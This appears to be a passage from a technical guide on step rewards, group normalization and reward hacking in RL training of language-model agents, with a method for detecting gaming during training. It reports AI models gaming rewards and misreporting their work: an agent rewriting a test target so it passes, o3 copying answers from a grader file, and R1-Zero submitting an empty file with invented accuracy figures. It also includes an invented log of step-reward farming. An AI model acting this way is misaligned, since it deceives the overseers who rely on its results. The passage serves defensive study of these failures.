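| Steps are hard to define | Yes | Rarely, since each call is a step | No, since the check grades the current state |
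| Steps are hard to judge | Yes | Yes, since the rule checks only form | Only if nobody knows the correct state |
| The agent can exploit errors | Yes | Yes | Yes, through gaps in the check |
| Retraining is expensive | Yes | No | No |
| Other good routes earn less | Possibly | Yes, if they need fewer calls | Only if the milestones prescribe a route |
| The agent may learn to hide its reasoning | If the PRM reads the reasoning | No | No |

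Agents can exploit all three, but errors in a program are easier to fix. If a progress check accepts an empty database, the designer can reproduce the fault, change a few lines and add the case to the tests. If a PRM gives a high score to an empty answer, the designer has to retrain the PRM and cannot be sure which similar answers it will still accept.

Hu and colleagues could build their checks because they generated the tasks themselves. For ordinary software repositories or open research questions, a program to do such checks may cost more than a PRM or be impossible to write.

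### When each choice is reasonable

A developer can begin by running the untrained agent several times on each task. If most tasks produce both successes and failures, and a program can reliably check the result, outcome reward alone is the sensible default. DeepSeek was close to this situation with R1-Zero, where a step reward would have added new ways to game the training for a small expected gain.

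If almost every group fails, fine-tuning on good examples is worth trying first, as Zhao and colleagues did with about 2,000 conversations. It raises the success rate without changing the reward. If success is still rare and the designer knows what correct intermediate work looks like, deterministic progress checks are the next option. Rewarding a tool call just for its form is hard to justify once the agent can write valid calls.

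Using a PRM becomes reasonable when verified answers are scarce or nobody can write down the correct intermediate states. The developer should then limit the total reward it can give, train on as many verified outcomes as possible, and either update the scorer or use it only briefly, as DeepSeek did with its preference rewards. For an agent, the scorer's input should be actions and results, not private reasoning. If the developer cannot verify any outcomes, a rising score may reflect either better work or better gaming, so it is safer to use the PRM only to choose among finished rollouts.

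## When step rewards should count: outcome gates, failed attempts and normalization

Whatever method scores the steps, the designer also has to decide which rollouts can earn step rewards. The trainer can apply them only to successful rollouts, only to groups in which every rollout failed, to all rollouts, or only early in training. These options differ mostly in how they treat failed rollouts, where step rewards help most and are easiest to game.

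### Step rewards only for correct results

An outcome gate gives step rewards only if the final result is correct. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used one to train a judge with search tools. The judge receives a question and two long answers, looks up evidence in Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature, and picks the better answer. Its reward is

R = y + λ × y × t

where y is 1 if the judge picks the right answer and 0 otherwise, t is a score for choosing suitable tools, and λ is 0.5. The factor y in the second term is the gate.

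Hu, Shi and colleagues compared this with two other rewards. With outcome reward alone, the judge searched too little. It wrote shorter responses, guessed directly and became noticeably less accurate. With the tool score but no gate, it searched too much, both in training and in later tests. They suggest this was because the judge still earned a sizeable tool reward when its judgement was wrong. They give no accuracy figures for either version, so the size of both effects is unknown.

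The next table shows what the gate changes if t is 1 for the right tool and 0 for no tool.

| Rollout | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool, right answer | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right tool, wrong answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| No tool, right answer | 1 | 1 |
| No tool, wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

A judge that ignores the evidence still picks the right answer half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average if it guesses without searching. If an empty search earns a bonus of 0.5, the average rises to 1.0. With a gate that grants the bonus only when the answer is right, the average rises to 0.75, so the gate halves the gain from an empty search but does not remove it. The gate works better when success is hard to guess. If an agent that only pursues step rewards completes the task 1% of the time, a gated bonus of 0.5 adds 0.005 to its average reward.

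When every rollout in a group fails, a strict gate sets all step rewards to 0, so the group teaches the agent nothing, just as with outcome reward alone. This rarely happens with a judge choosing between two options, since five random guesses are all wrong only 3% of the time. But if an agent succeeds 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight fail completely. Gated step rewards therefore can't help an agent reach its first successes, though they can improve how it works once it sometimes succeeds.

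### Scores trained to predict success

A designer can instead score failed attempts with a scorer that has learned how steps affect the outcome. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose such a method for mathematics, called Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). For each step t, the scorer estimates h_t, the probability that the solution goes wrong at that step, assuming that everything before it was right. The estimated probability that a solution of T steps reaches the correct answer is then

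S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

Each step earns log(1 − h_t), so the step rewards add up to log S.

Suppose the three steps of a solution have error probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05. Their rewards are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.05, which add up to −0.38, and S is 0.68. If the model inserts 20 filler steps with an error probability of 0.01 each, S falls to 0.56 and the total to −0.58. As with the Clip rule, no step can raise the total, but a filler step leaves it unchanged if the scorer gives that step an error probability of zero.

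Zhang and colleagues derive these rewards from potential-based shaping, with log S as the potential. The shaping theorem guarantees that adding such rewards to an existing outcome reward won't change which policies are optimal, but their main experiment had no outcome reward. The model kept the whole final potential, so its reward depended only on the scorer's estimate of success. If the scorer fails to penalize a missing answer, a solution that stops after one harmless sentence can still earn close to the maximum reward of 0.

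The scorer learned from solutions with two labels, one for whether the final answer was correct and one for the first wrong step. To test the second label, Zhang and colleagues used the scorer to choose the best of several solutions to each MATH-500 problem. With no first-error labels, accuracy fell from 47.0% when the scorer chose among 8 solutions to 38.2% when it chose among 128. With all the first-error labels, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6%. A good scorer should do better with more solutions to choose from, so the fall suggests that the scorer trained without these labels gave some of its highest scores to wrong solutions. Training the total to predict success was therefore not enough without labels showing where solutions go wrong.

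They then used the fully trained CRM scorer in reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For comparison, they trained the same model with an ordinary PRM and with PQM, a scorer that learns to rank steps. None of these runs used correct answers. With the PRM and PQM, the reward rose quickly, responses became very long, and a measure of repeated phrases came close to its maximum, while accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed early. With CRM, accuracy kept improving and training did not show this pattern.

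The table gives average accuracy, calculated from the published results. The last column leaves out three competition tests with only 30 or 40 problems each.

| Training reward | Six tests (%) | Three larger tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | 36.9 | 46.8 |
| PQM | 36.6 | 46.8 |
| PURE | 42.2 | 47.8 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 52.4 |
| Correct answers only | 43.7 | 50.9 |
| Correct answers and PRIME | 44.5 | 50.5 |
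| Correct answers and PURE | 46.7 | 54.6 |
| Correct answers and CRM | 49.7 | 55.2 |

When training didn't use correct answers, CRM did clearly better than the other learned scores. It beat training on correct answers alone by 4.9 points across all six tests, but by only 1.4 points on the larger ones (both calculated before rounding). The small tests are noisy. For example, adding correct answers to CRM lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems.

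CRM thus gives failed solutions a usable reward, at least in mathematics. Agents can recover from many mistakes, so an agent version would need labels for the first irrecoverable one. The trainer also didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so this experiment avoided a problem that affects many other uses of step rewards.

### Why a small weight may not protect

Another rule uses step rewards only when every rollout in a group fails, to rank the failures. If any rollout succeeds, the trainer uses only outcomes, so a failed rollout can never outrank a successful one in the same group, however much step reward it has collected. The stage rewards in *Lean4AgenticRL* follow a similar rule.

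More often, designers apply step rewards to every rollout but give them a small weight so that the outcome dominates. Group normalization can undo the effect of that small weight. Suppose four failed rollouts have step totals of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Their mean is 0.03 and their standard deviation is about 0.022. The table shows their advantages with and without division by the standard deviation, and compares them with a group in which one rollout succeeds.

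| Rewards in the group | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 |
| 0, 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.003, −0.001, 0.001, 0.003 |
| 0, 0.02, 0.04, 1.06 | −0.62, −0.58, −0.53, 1.73 | −0.28, −0.26, −0.24, 0.78 |

In the third group, the successful rollout gets by far the largest advantage and the failures get similar advantages, as the designer intended. In the first two groups, the step rewards alone determine the advantages, and dividing all of them by ten makes no difference because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. The constant ε in the denominator noticeably reduces the advantages only when the step rewards are very small. If ε is one millionth, the designer would have to divide the original step rewards by about 10,000 before the largest advantage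 fell even to 0.93.

Groups in which every rollout succeeds have the same problem. Suppose all five of OpenReward's judgements in a group are correct, but one was made without using a tool. At λ = 0.5, the four rollouts that used a tool get a reward of 1.5 and the other gets 1.0, which gives it an advantage of −2.0. Its advantage would be the same at λ = 0.01. This may partly explain why doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 made no significant difference to OpenReward's accuracy, though Hu, Shi and colleagues did not test this.

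The effect on gaming can be large. Suppose a group contains seven honest rollouts, each with a 5% chance of earning 1 for success, and one that never succeeds but farms 0.01 in step rewards. An honest rollout earns 0.05 on average, so farming is the worse choice. Without the division, training discourages farming, giving that rollout an average advantage of −0.035. The division raises this average to about +1.7. In 70% of such groups nobody succeeds, and the farming rollout then gets +2.65 for having the only reward above 0.

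If the honest rollouts succeed half the time, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the farming rollout an average advantage of about −0.9. The small weight therefore protects an agent that already succeeds often, but not one that rarely succeeds. Ranking only failed groups gives nearly the same result, because the harm comes from those groups. Comparing the expected returns of farming and honest work before training, as recommended earlier, is also reliable only if the trainer does not do this division.

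### The Dark Room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a July 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, Wang, examines this effect in agent training. Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a household task. The agent earned 10 for success and 0 for failure, plus 0.1 times the change in its prediction score at each step. It predicted features such as its next location and whether it would see any objects. These prediction rewards could add at most one-hundredth of the reward for success.

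Eleven runs, nine on ALFWorld and two on WebShop, a simulated online shop, kept this reward throughout and used ordinary group normalization. All eleven collapsed. On ALFWorld, prediction accuracy ended near 100% and the success rate near 0%. The 4-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 34% at training step 25, started to decline around step 45 and solved none of its test tasks at step 85.

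Wang replayed a collapsed model with 1.7 billion parameters and compared it with a healthy one of the same size, using 12 attempts each. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per attempt and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, while the healthy agent visited 4.6 locations and repeated its previous action 21% of the time. An agent that stays put and repeats the same action can easily predict what it will see next. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

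Only 0.5% of the collapsed agent's actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent, so a developer who watched only prediction accuracy and the rate of valid actions would have seen steady improvement.

Wang explains the collapse as a feedback loop. In an all-fail group, the only differences in reward come from the predictions and from a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. Normalization turns these differences into large advantages, so training favours predictable behaviour. The agent then succeeds less often, which produces more all-fail groups and gives the predictions more influence. In the two runs where Wang recorded the share of all-fail groups, that share rose to 100% as the success rate fell to zero.

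The amplification was stronger than in the example with four rollouts because the trainer normalized individual steps, pooling up to 200 from each group of four rollouts. The largest possible advantage grows with the size of the pool, from about 1.7 for four values to about 14 for 200. If one step earns 0.1 and the other 199 earn nothing, that step gets an advantage of about 14, and it would get the same advantage if it earned 0.01. Wang measured advantages between 5 and 9. The limit of 0.1 on the rollout's total didn't prevent this because the trainer never used the total.

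### What prevented the collapse

Wang then changed one part of the training at a time. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. The first column of figures averages the last six checks during training. The second comes from a larger test of the final model, which Wang did not run for every version.

| Training | Success during training (%) | Success on 140 tasks (%) |
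|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 49.5 | 42.9 |
| With prediction reward, weight 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| With prediction reward, weight 0.01 | 1.0 | |
| With prediction reward, groups of 16 | 0.0 | |
| With prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Outcome reward only, no division | 52.6 | 57.9 |
| With prediction reward, all-fail groups discarded | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| With random step rewards instead of predictions | 23.4 | |

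A weight of 0.01 led to the same collapse as a weight of 0.1, as expected from the arithmetic. Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. The prediction reward then did no harm, but it didn't help either, since the same trainer did at least as well with outcome reward alone. No version that Wang tested on ALFWorld or WebShop measurably improved on a comparable run without the step reward.

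Discarding all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, which supports Wang's account of where the pressure comes from. This meant ignoring 23% to 77% of the steps in each update. The run with random step rewards did badly but never fell permanently to zero, so a complete collapse seems to require a reward the agent can learn to raise.

Three other training algorithms did not fail with the same prediction reward. One used a second model to predict returns, one subtracted the average of the other rollouts without dividing, and one divided by the standard deviation of the entire batch. The failure therefore appears to come from dividing by the standard deviation of a single group.

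In two runs, normalizing the outcome and step rewards separately and capping the step part at 0.1 prevented the collapse, but success on the 140 tasks was 27.9% and 32.1%, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for outcome reward alone. Separate normalization still enlarges very small differences between step rewards until they reach the cap.

Removing the division did not help once the agent had collapsed. Wang trained a collapsed model for 50 more steps without the division, but it failed every test task at each of 11 checks. All its rollouts failed and nearly all its predictions were correct, so the rewards gave it almost nothing to learn from.

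Wang also tested a rule for warning of collapse early. It raises an alarm once the agent's choices have become less random, its prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and its rollouts last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule to three others, where it raised the alarm 73, 53 and 13 training steps before collapse. Among eleven runs that stayed healthy during training, it raised one alarm, for an agent that later did worse than expected in the larger test. Three collapses are too few to establish how reliable the rule is, and Wang did not apply it to runs that finished later.

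Wang registered many of the predictions before the runs finished, including that removing the division would prevent the collapse and that weights from 0.01 to 0.1 would give similar results. The collapse also recurred across model sizes, weights and group sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence is weaker for smaller differences, such as 40% against 50%, because Wang ran most versions only once. All the main comparisons used the same model family and the same kind of prediction reward.

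### Why TEV-GYM could benefit from ranking failures

Wang's result seems to conflict with TEV-GYM, where Hu, Pramanick and colleagues also let step rewards create differences within all-fail groups and their agent improved slightly. Their published formula also divides by the standard deviation, which implies that their weight of 0.25 gives no protection in a group where every rollout fails, though they didn't test this.

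The results probably differ because the two rewards measure different things. TEV-GYM compares the agent's files with a hidden correct state, so an agent normally has to do part of the task to score higher than another failed rollout. When normalization enlarges the score difference, it strengthens behaviour that leads toward success. Wang's reward measured the agent's own predictions, which the agent could improve by avoiding everything unfamiliar. Normalization then strengthened this avoidance, which made success less likely.

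This explanation is an inference, because neither study tested both rewards under otherwise equal conditions. Wang's results also complicate it, since two other step rewards that the agent could influence, one for recalling earlier information and one for improving its prediction accuracy, did not cause a complete collapse. The studies also differ in other ways. For example, the TEV-GYM trainer used a separate baseline for each turn, while Wang's pooled all the steps in a group. A direct test would train agents on the same tasks with each reward, with and without the division.

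A similar inference applies to *Lean4AgenticRL*, where a stage adds or subtracts only 0.2 in a failed rollout. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, that weight cancels in a group where every rollout fails, and 0.02 would produce the same advantages. The paper doesn't report a test of this. If the inference is right, the judge's verdicts have full influence in groups with no successful rollout to offset them, and a language-model judge is easier to mislead than a comparison with correct files.

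A designer who wants to rank failures therefore has two safeguards: using only a step reward that the agent can hardly raise without doing the work, or subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so that the step reward's chosen weight keeps its effect. The second option also makes step rewards less helpful, because four failures whose rewards differ by a few hundredths then produce advantages of a few hundredths.

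### Withdrawing partial credit during training

The remaining option is to use partial credit early, when success is rare, and remove it later. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning tasks. The agent uses six tools to look up information such as flights and hotels, then writes an itinerary. A program checks the itinerary against commonsense rules, such as not inventing places, and against the user's requirements, such as a budget. The itinerary succeeds only if it passes every check.

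They compared four rewards:

- The summed reward adds up all the detailed scores, including the share of checks passed in each of the two categories.
- The coarser reward gives 1 for passing all the commonsense checks, 1 for meeting all the user's requirements, and 1 for success.
- The success-only reward gives 1 for success and nothing otherwise.
- The curriculum starts with the summed reward and moves to the success-only reward during training.

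All four rewards depend only on the finished itinerary, so an agent can't earn more by repeating a search. The experiment therefore compares forms of partial credit and does not test defences against repetition.

Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,198 successful examples, then trained them on about 1,000 planning tasks in groups of eight. The table shows the success rate on 1,000 test itineraries and then the average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions that the agents could answer by searching Wikipedia.

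| Reward | 1.5B: trips / questions (%) | 3B: trips / questions (%) | 7B: trips / questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.9 / 11.5 | 12.2 / 30.7 | 19.7 / 41.9 |
| Summed | 33.1 / 24.3 | 47.0 / 31.6 | 62.8 / 36.7 |
| Coarser | 30.1 / 25.6 | 48.2 / 34.2 | 58.9 / 42.9 |
| Success only | 33.8 / 21.8 | 46.6 / 31.6 | 60.9 / 38.7 |
| Curriculum | 34.9 / 16.9 | 49.9 / 35.0 | 57.0 / 41.1 |

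The two smaller models had their best success rates on trips with the curriculum, and the largest had its best with the summed reward. Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models need staged guidance and that success-only rewards are suboptimal. The second conclusion is stronger than the figures justify, because the success-only reward came within 1.1 points of the best result for the smallest model, 3.3 for the middle one and 1.9 for the largest. Each success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the limited number of test tasks alone.

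Success-only training raised the smallest model's success rate from 6.9% to 33.8%. At the starting rate, about 56% of groups of eight attempts would fail completely if all tasks were equally hard, but the remaining groups were enough for the model to improve. Fine-tuning made this possible, because the two smaller models never succeeded on the test before it, and a success-only reward would probably have given them nothing to learn from.

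Partial credit also improved the commonsense score more than the overall success rate. With the summed reward, the 3-billion-parameter model passed all the commonsense checks on 82.5% of trips, compared with 76.1% with the success-only reward. Its overall success rate was only 0.4 points higher, because the share of trips that met all the user's requirements was almost the same. A developer who tracked only the commonsense score would have overestimated the benefit, though this isn't evidence of gaming.

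The ranking is different on factual questions. The summed reward was best for the largest model on trips but lowered its accuracy on questions from 41.9% to 36.7%. Only the coarser reward, of the four, did not reduce this model's accuracy on questions. For the smallest model, the curriculum was best on trips and worst on questions. Designers who need an agent for several kinds of task should therefore test it on each kind before choosing a reward.

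When step rewards can be exploited, the timing of their removal is critical. Wang reduced the weight of the prediction reward from 0.1 to zero on two schedules. On the slower one, the agent's performance began to decline around step 57, when the weight was still 0.068, and then collapsed. It didn't recover in the last 30 or so steps, even though the weight was below 0.01. On the faster schedule, the weight reached zero while the success rate was still in its early rise. The agent didn't collapse and finished at 40.1%, below the 49.5% reached with outcome reward alone.

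Normalization helps explain why the slow schedule failed. If step rewards cause nearly all the variation in an all-fail group, lowering their weight from 0.1 to 0.05 barely changes the advantages. A schedule that lowers the weight gradually can therefore have the same effect as removing the step reward suddenly near the end, by which time the agent may already have collapsed. Without the division, each reduction would weaken the step reward in proportion.

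The right time to withdraw the step reward is hard to know in advance. In Wang's runs with a constant weight, the decline began at training step 15 to 20 for the smallest model and at about step 45 to 48 for the two larger ones. Instead of choosing a fixed training step, a designer can tie the withdrawal to the measured success rate, for example by removing the step reward once most groups contain at least one success. Saving copies of the model from before the withdrawal is also worthwhile, because further training did not restore Wang's collapsed agents.

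## Checking a training run for gaming

Calculations and tests before training catch only the exploits that the designer thought of, so the developer also has to check the run itself. The usual sign of gaming is a step reward that keeps rising while the success rate stalls or falls. The total reward can still rise when this happens. For example, if success earns a reward of 1, the success rate falls by 13 percentage points and the average step reward rises by 0.25, the total rises by 0.12.

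### What to record at each checkpoint

The developer first sets aside some tasks that the agent never trains on, then runs every saved checkpoint on those same tasks. Success on the training tasks is a poor substitute, because the trainer may drop easy tasks or move on to harder ones, and the success rate then changes even if the agent does not. The procedure at each checkpoint is:

1. Log the step reward and the outcome reward separately, before normalization. Advantages are useless here because they average zero within every group.
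2. Measure success on the held-out tasks, using only the final check.
3. Count the steps per rollout and the share of calls that repeat an earlier call although nothing has changed in between. Keep separate counts for successful, failed and discarded rollouts.
4. Sort the failed rollouts by step reward and read the highest-paid ones.
5. Rescore a sample with a grader that plays no part in training.

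The quickest way to find an exploit is to read the failed rollouts that earned the most reward. Some of these contain honest partial work, so the developer has to check what each rewarded step changed. Because these rollouts were picked for their high reward, they can't be used to estimate how common an exploit is. That takes a large random sample. If 50 random rollouts contain no gaming, the true rate could still be almost 6%.

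Some exploits are hard to spot by reading. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length as examples in models trained on a language-model judge's scores. An independent grader can help detect these.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same held-out responses every 20 training steps. One useful figure is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. The warning sign is that the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall. A constant gap between them may only mean that one judge is more lenient.

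*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three judges from different model families and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree that it is. It treats their verdict as a stronger reference than the training judge's, but not as ground truth. The three judges apply the same criteria as the training judge, so they can reveal its errors but not a fault in the criteria. If the checklist has no item for whether the bug is fixed, all the judges may approve a program that still has it. The final check on held-out tasks covers that case.

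The developer can also rerun earlier tests on a checkpoint, such as altering tool results, inserting repetitions and trying new gaming probes on the grader. Alongside these tests, the developer can track repetition curves and apply Wang's early-warning rule.

### An invented run log

The log below is invented. A coding agent earns a reward of 1 for a correct fix and 0.1 whenever a language-model judge accepts one of the task's five stages, such as reproducing the bug or testing the fix. Because of a mistake in the reward design, the agent can earn the 0.1 more than once for the same stage. Each checkpoint attempts the same 200 held-out tasks.

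| Training steps | Success (%) | Step reward | Total reward | Step reward in failed rollouts | Calls per rollout | Repeated calls (%) | Accepted stages that another grader confirms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 14 | 6 | 92 |
| 200 | 31 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 18 | 8 | 90 |
| 300 | 27 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 26 | 22 | 68 |
| 400 | 14 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 37 | 47 | 41 |

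At training step 200, there is no reason in the log to stop the run. The agent makes more calls than before, but it also solves more tasks, and the other grader still confirms nearly all the stages.

At step 300, success has fallen from 62 tasks to 54. Each success rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the drop alone could be chance, but the other columns make that unlikely. The average step reward is 0.55, although an agent that completes every stage once earns only 0.5, so the judge must be rewarding some stages twice. Failed rollouts now earn about as much step reward as successful ones, and the other grader rejects a third of the accepted stages.

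The developer should therefore stop the run at step 300 and keep the checkpoint from step 200. Waiting until step 400 would remove any doubt but waste 100 training steps. Continuing from a late checkpoint is also risky, because Wang's agent did not recover from its collapse after he removed the cause. A developer who chose the checkpoint by total reward would pick step 400, where the agent solves the fewest tasks.

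Before resuming from step 200, the developer has to correct the reward so that the agent can earn it only once per stage. Otherwise the agent will probably find the same exploit again. The developer should measure the final model's success rate on a fresh set of tasks, because picking the best of several checkpoints slightly inflates its score on the tasks used to pick it.

The next run also needs the full set of checks. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the point at which gaming takes over in coding models varies substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs of the same recipe. The initial rate of gaming does not determine when this happens. Stopping every run at step 200 would therefore be too late for some and needlessly early for others.

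### More tool calls without step rewards

A rise in tool calls is weak evidence of gaming, because it can happen even when the calls earn no reward. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked examples and then trained it on mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The reward depended only on the final answer. On AIME competition problems, the average number of turns with a tool call rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during training, out of 16 allowed.

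Outcome reward does not penalize tool calls. As Zeng and colleagues explain, if another call raises the chance of a correct answer from 50.0% to 50.1%, the agent earns more reward on average by making it. Outcome reward also reinforces any useless calls in a successful rollout.

To test this explanation, they trained the model further and subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer. Across three test sets, the average number of turns with a call fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while accuracy fell only from 51.9% to 50.8%, so most of the calls were unnecessary. Some may have helped, since accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 40.0% to 35.8%, but that test has only 30 problems. The experiments used only Python for mathematics, so the size of the effect may differ for search engines or software tools.

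A developer can test whether step rewards caused a rise in repeated calls by training the same starting model on outcome reward alone. Suppose repeated calls rise from 6% to 22% with step rewards. If they rise to 20% with outcome reward alone, the step rewards explain little of the increase, but if they reach only 7%, the step rewards are the likely cause.

### Overfitting and ordinary mistakes

Success on held-out tasks can also fall because of overfitting, in which the model memorizes its training tasks instead of learning something general. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this from over-optimization, in which the model gets better at earning the reward but the reward measures the wrong thing. The developer can tell the two apart by checking the step reward on held-out tasks. Overfitting usually lowers it along with success, while an exploit that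 works across tasks, such as repeating rewarded calls, raises it. In the invented log, this reward rises at every checkpoint, which points to gaming.

When a program passes the tests the agent can see but fails hidden ones, the agent may have gamed the tests, or the program may simply contain a bug. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had to tell these apart in *Countdown-Code*, where they gave coding models up to three visible tests per problem and hid the rest. One model, asked for a function that adds up squares, gamed its two visible tests with a program that returned 6 for [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9] and 0 for everything else. The same model's program for a different problem was a mistake rather than gaming, because it used a general method but left out the step that sets the smallest number to 1.

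The researchers used a language model to separate the two kinds of failure. Its labels matched human labels 75% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the test set. An automatic count of gaming is therefore an estimate, and the developer should check a sample by hand.

### When the tool-call format breaks down

Training can also collapse because the agent stops writing usable tool calls. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. The models had to complete conversations that needed several tool calls. The reward was 1 if the final state and the calls matched the reference solution and 0 otherwise, so there were no step rewards to exploit.

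The cause was that training made some control tokens too probable. These tokens are special markers that show where a tool call or a turn begins and ends. At first, stray markers appeared in ordinary text. Later, most of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's output was a marker that opens a tool call followed directly by one that ends the turn. The model's average score on the test conversations fell from 3.5% to 0%.

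The signs differ from those of gaming. The reward drops suddenly instead of rising, and the outputs shrink to almost nothing. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, jumps and stays high. In Wang's collapsed runs, by contrast, nearly every action was valid and prediction accuracy was near its maximum.

Another check is to test the model in a different call format. On ACEBench, a separate set of tasks, the collapsed model scored 0% in the format it had trained with, down from 31.6% before training. In another format it scored 24.75%, almost the same as the original model's 26.0%. Hao and colleagues conclude that the model could still use tools and that the damage was specific to the format. Their evidence comes from simple tasks, since both models scored 0% on multi-turn tasks in the other format.

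The remedy also differs, because there is no step reward to change. Alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on correct examples raised the first model's score to between 20% and 26%, and the second model's from 12.5% to between 19% and 23%. Fine-tuning only once, before reinforcement learning, prevented the collapse in the first model but not in the second.

Invalid calls can still be a form of gaming. Cursor's Composer learned to make them because the trainer discarded those examples instead of penalizing them. A developer who sees many invalid calls should check what reward those examples receive and whether they stay in the training data.

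### Gaming in a testbed with a known true reward

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly how often the agent games the reward. Controlled tests can measure this by checking the true result separately. Khalifa and colleagues built *Countdown-Code* for this purpose. The model has to combine several given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test, and it can change both.

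The measured reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the solution reaches the original target with the original numbers. A measured reward of 1 with a true reward of 0 is gaming. For example, one model could not make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, so it changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to game the test. They then fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the returned test. About 1.2% of these solutions contained cheating, which was enough for most of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to learn to game the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not gamed the test before, now did so on 96.3% of problems, but Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to.

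Removing the cheating examples kept gaming by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and its true reward reached about 0.78. This is good evidence that those few examples caused the problem. A developer who fine-tunes an agent before using step rewards should therefore check the examples as well as the run. Keeping only examples with a correct final result would still leave in any that solve the task but also repeat calls that earn step rewards.

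The true reward did not always fall when gaming began. In two models it only stopped rising, so a plateau in held-out success is reason enough to read rollouts. A run with a low rate of gaming can still be failing. When the researchers added a strict instruction not to change the test, gaming fell below 20%, but the true reward fell to zero.

*Countdown-Code* shows how tampering with the final test can start and spread. It does not measure step-reward farming directly, because the model answers in a single turn and its main reward comes from that test. The result suggests but does not prove that bad examples could start step-reward farming in the same way.

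### Exploits by finished agents with tools

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models on longer tasks, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through server logs. The models could run commands and edit files. The benchmark scores correctness and exploits separately, because an agent can cheat and still get the right answer. In one case, OpenAI's o3 found a grader file that contained the answers and copied them.

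The main comparison uses two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, exploited the tasks in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Thaman describes V3's later training as focused on supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison isn't strictly between a model with reinforcement learning and one without. Thaman calls the result an association because the whole training process after pretraining differed.

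The exact rates should also be treated with caution. The stated sample is 60 cases per field (10 instances of six steps), so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. Yet the paper lists rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in the four fields without explaining how they arise.

Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit, with four changes:

- The grader ran outside the agent's environment, applied strict format checks and protected its files.
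- The agent could no longer see files that it did not need.
- File names or codes varied between tasks, so the agent could not guess intermediate results.
- Each step included a check that the agent had done the work.

Together, these changes reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Each change alone reduced exploits by only 20% to 42%, so a developer has reason to combine them.

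The benchmark doesn't measure step-reward farming directly either, because it tests models after training and doesn't reward individual steps. The closest behaviour is skipping required work and faking its results, which made up 31% of the exploits. In one task, R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, noticed that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. If there had been a milestone reward for that report, the agent would have received it. Checking the underlying work can stop this, but it would not stop an agent from repeating a valid call that is rewarded every time.

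Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, so a developer who searches only the reasoning would miss more than a quarter of them. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on harder versions of the tasks. Two Claude models with no exploits on the standard tasks had rates of 1.2% and 1.8% on the harder ones, though neither increase is large enough to be conclusive on its own. The held-out set should therefore include tasks as hard as the ones the agent will face after training.
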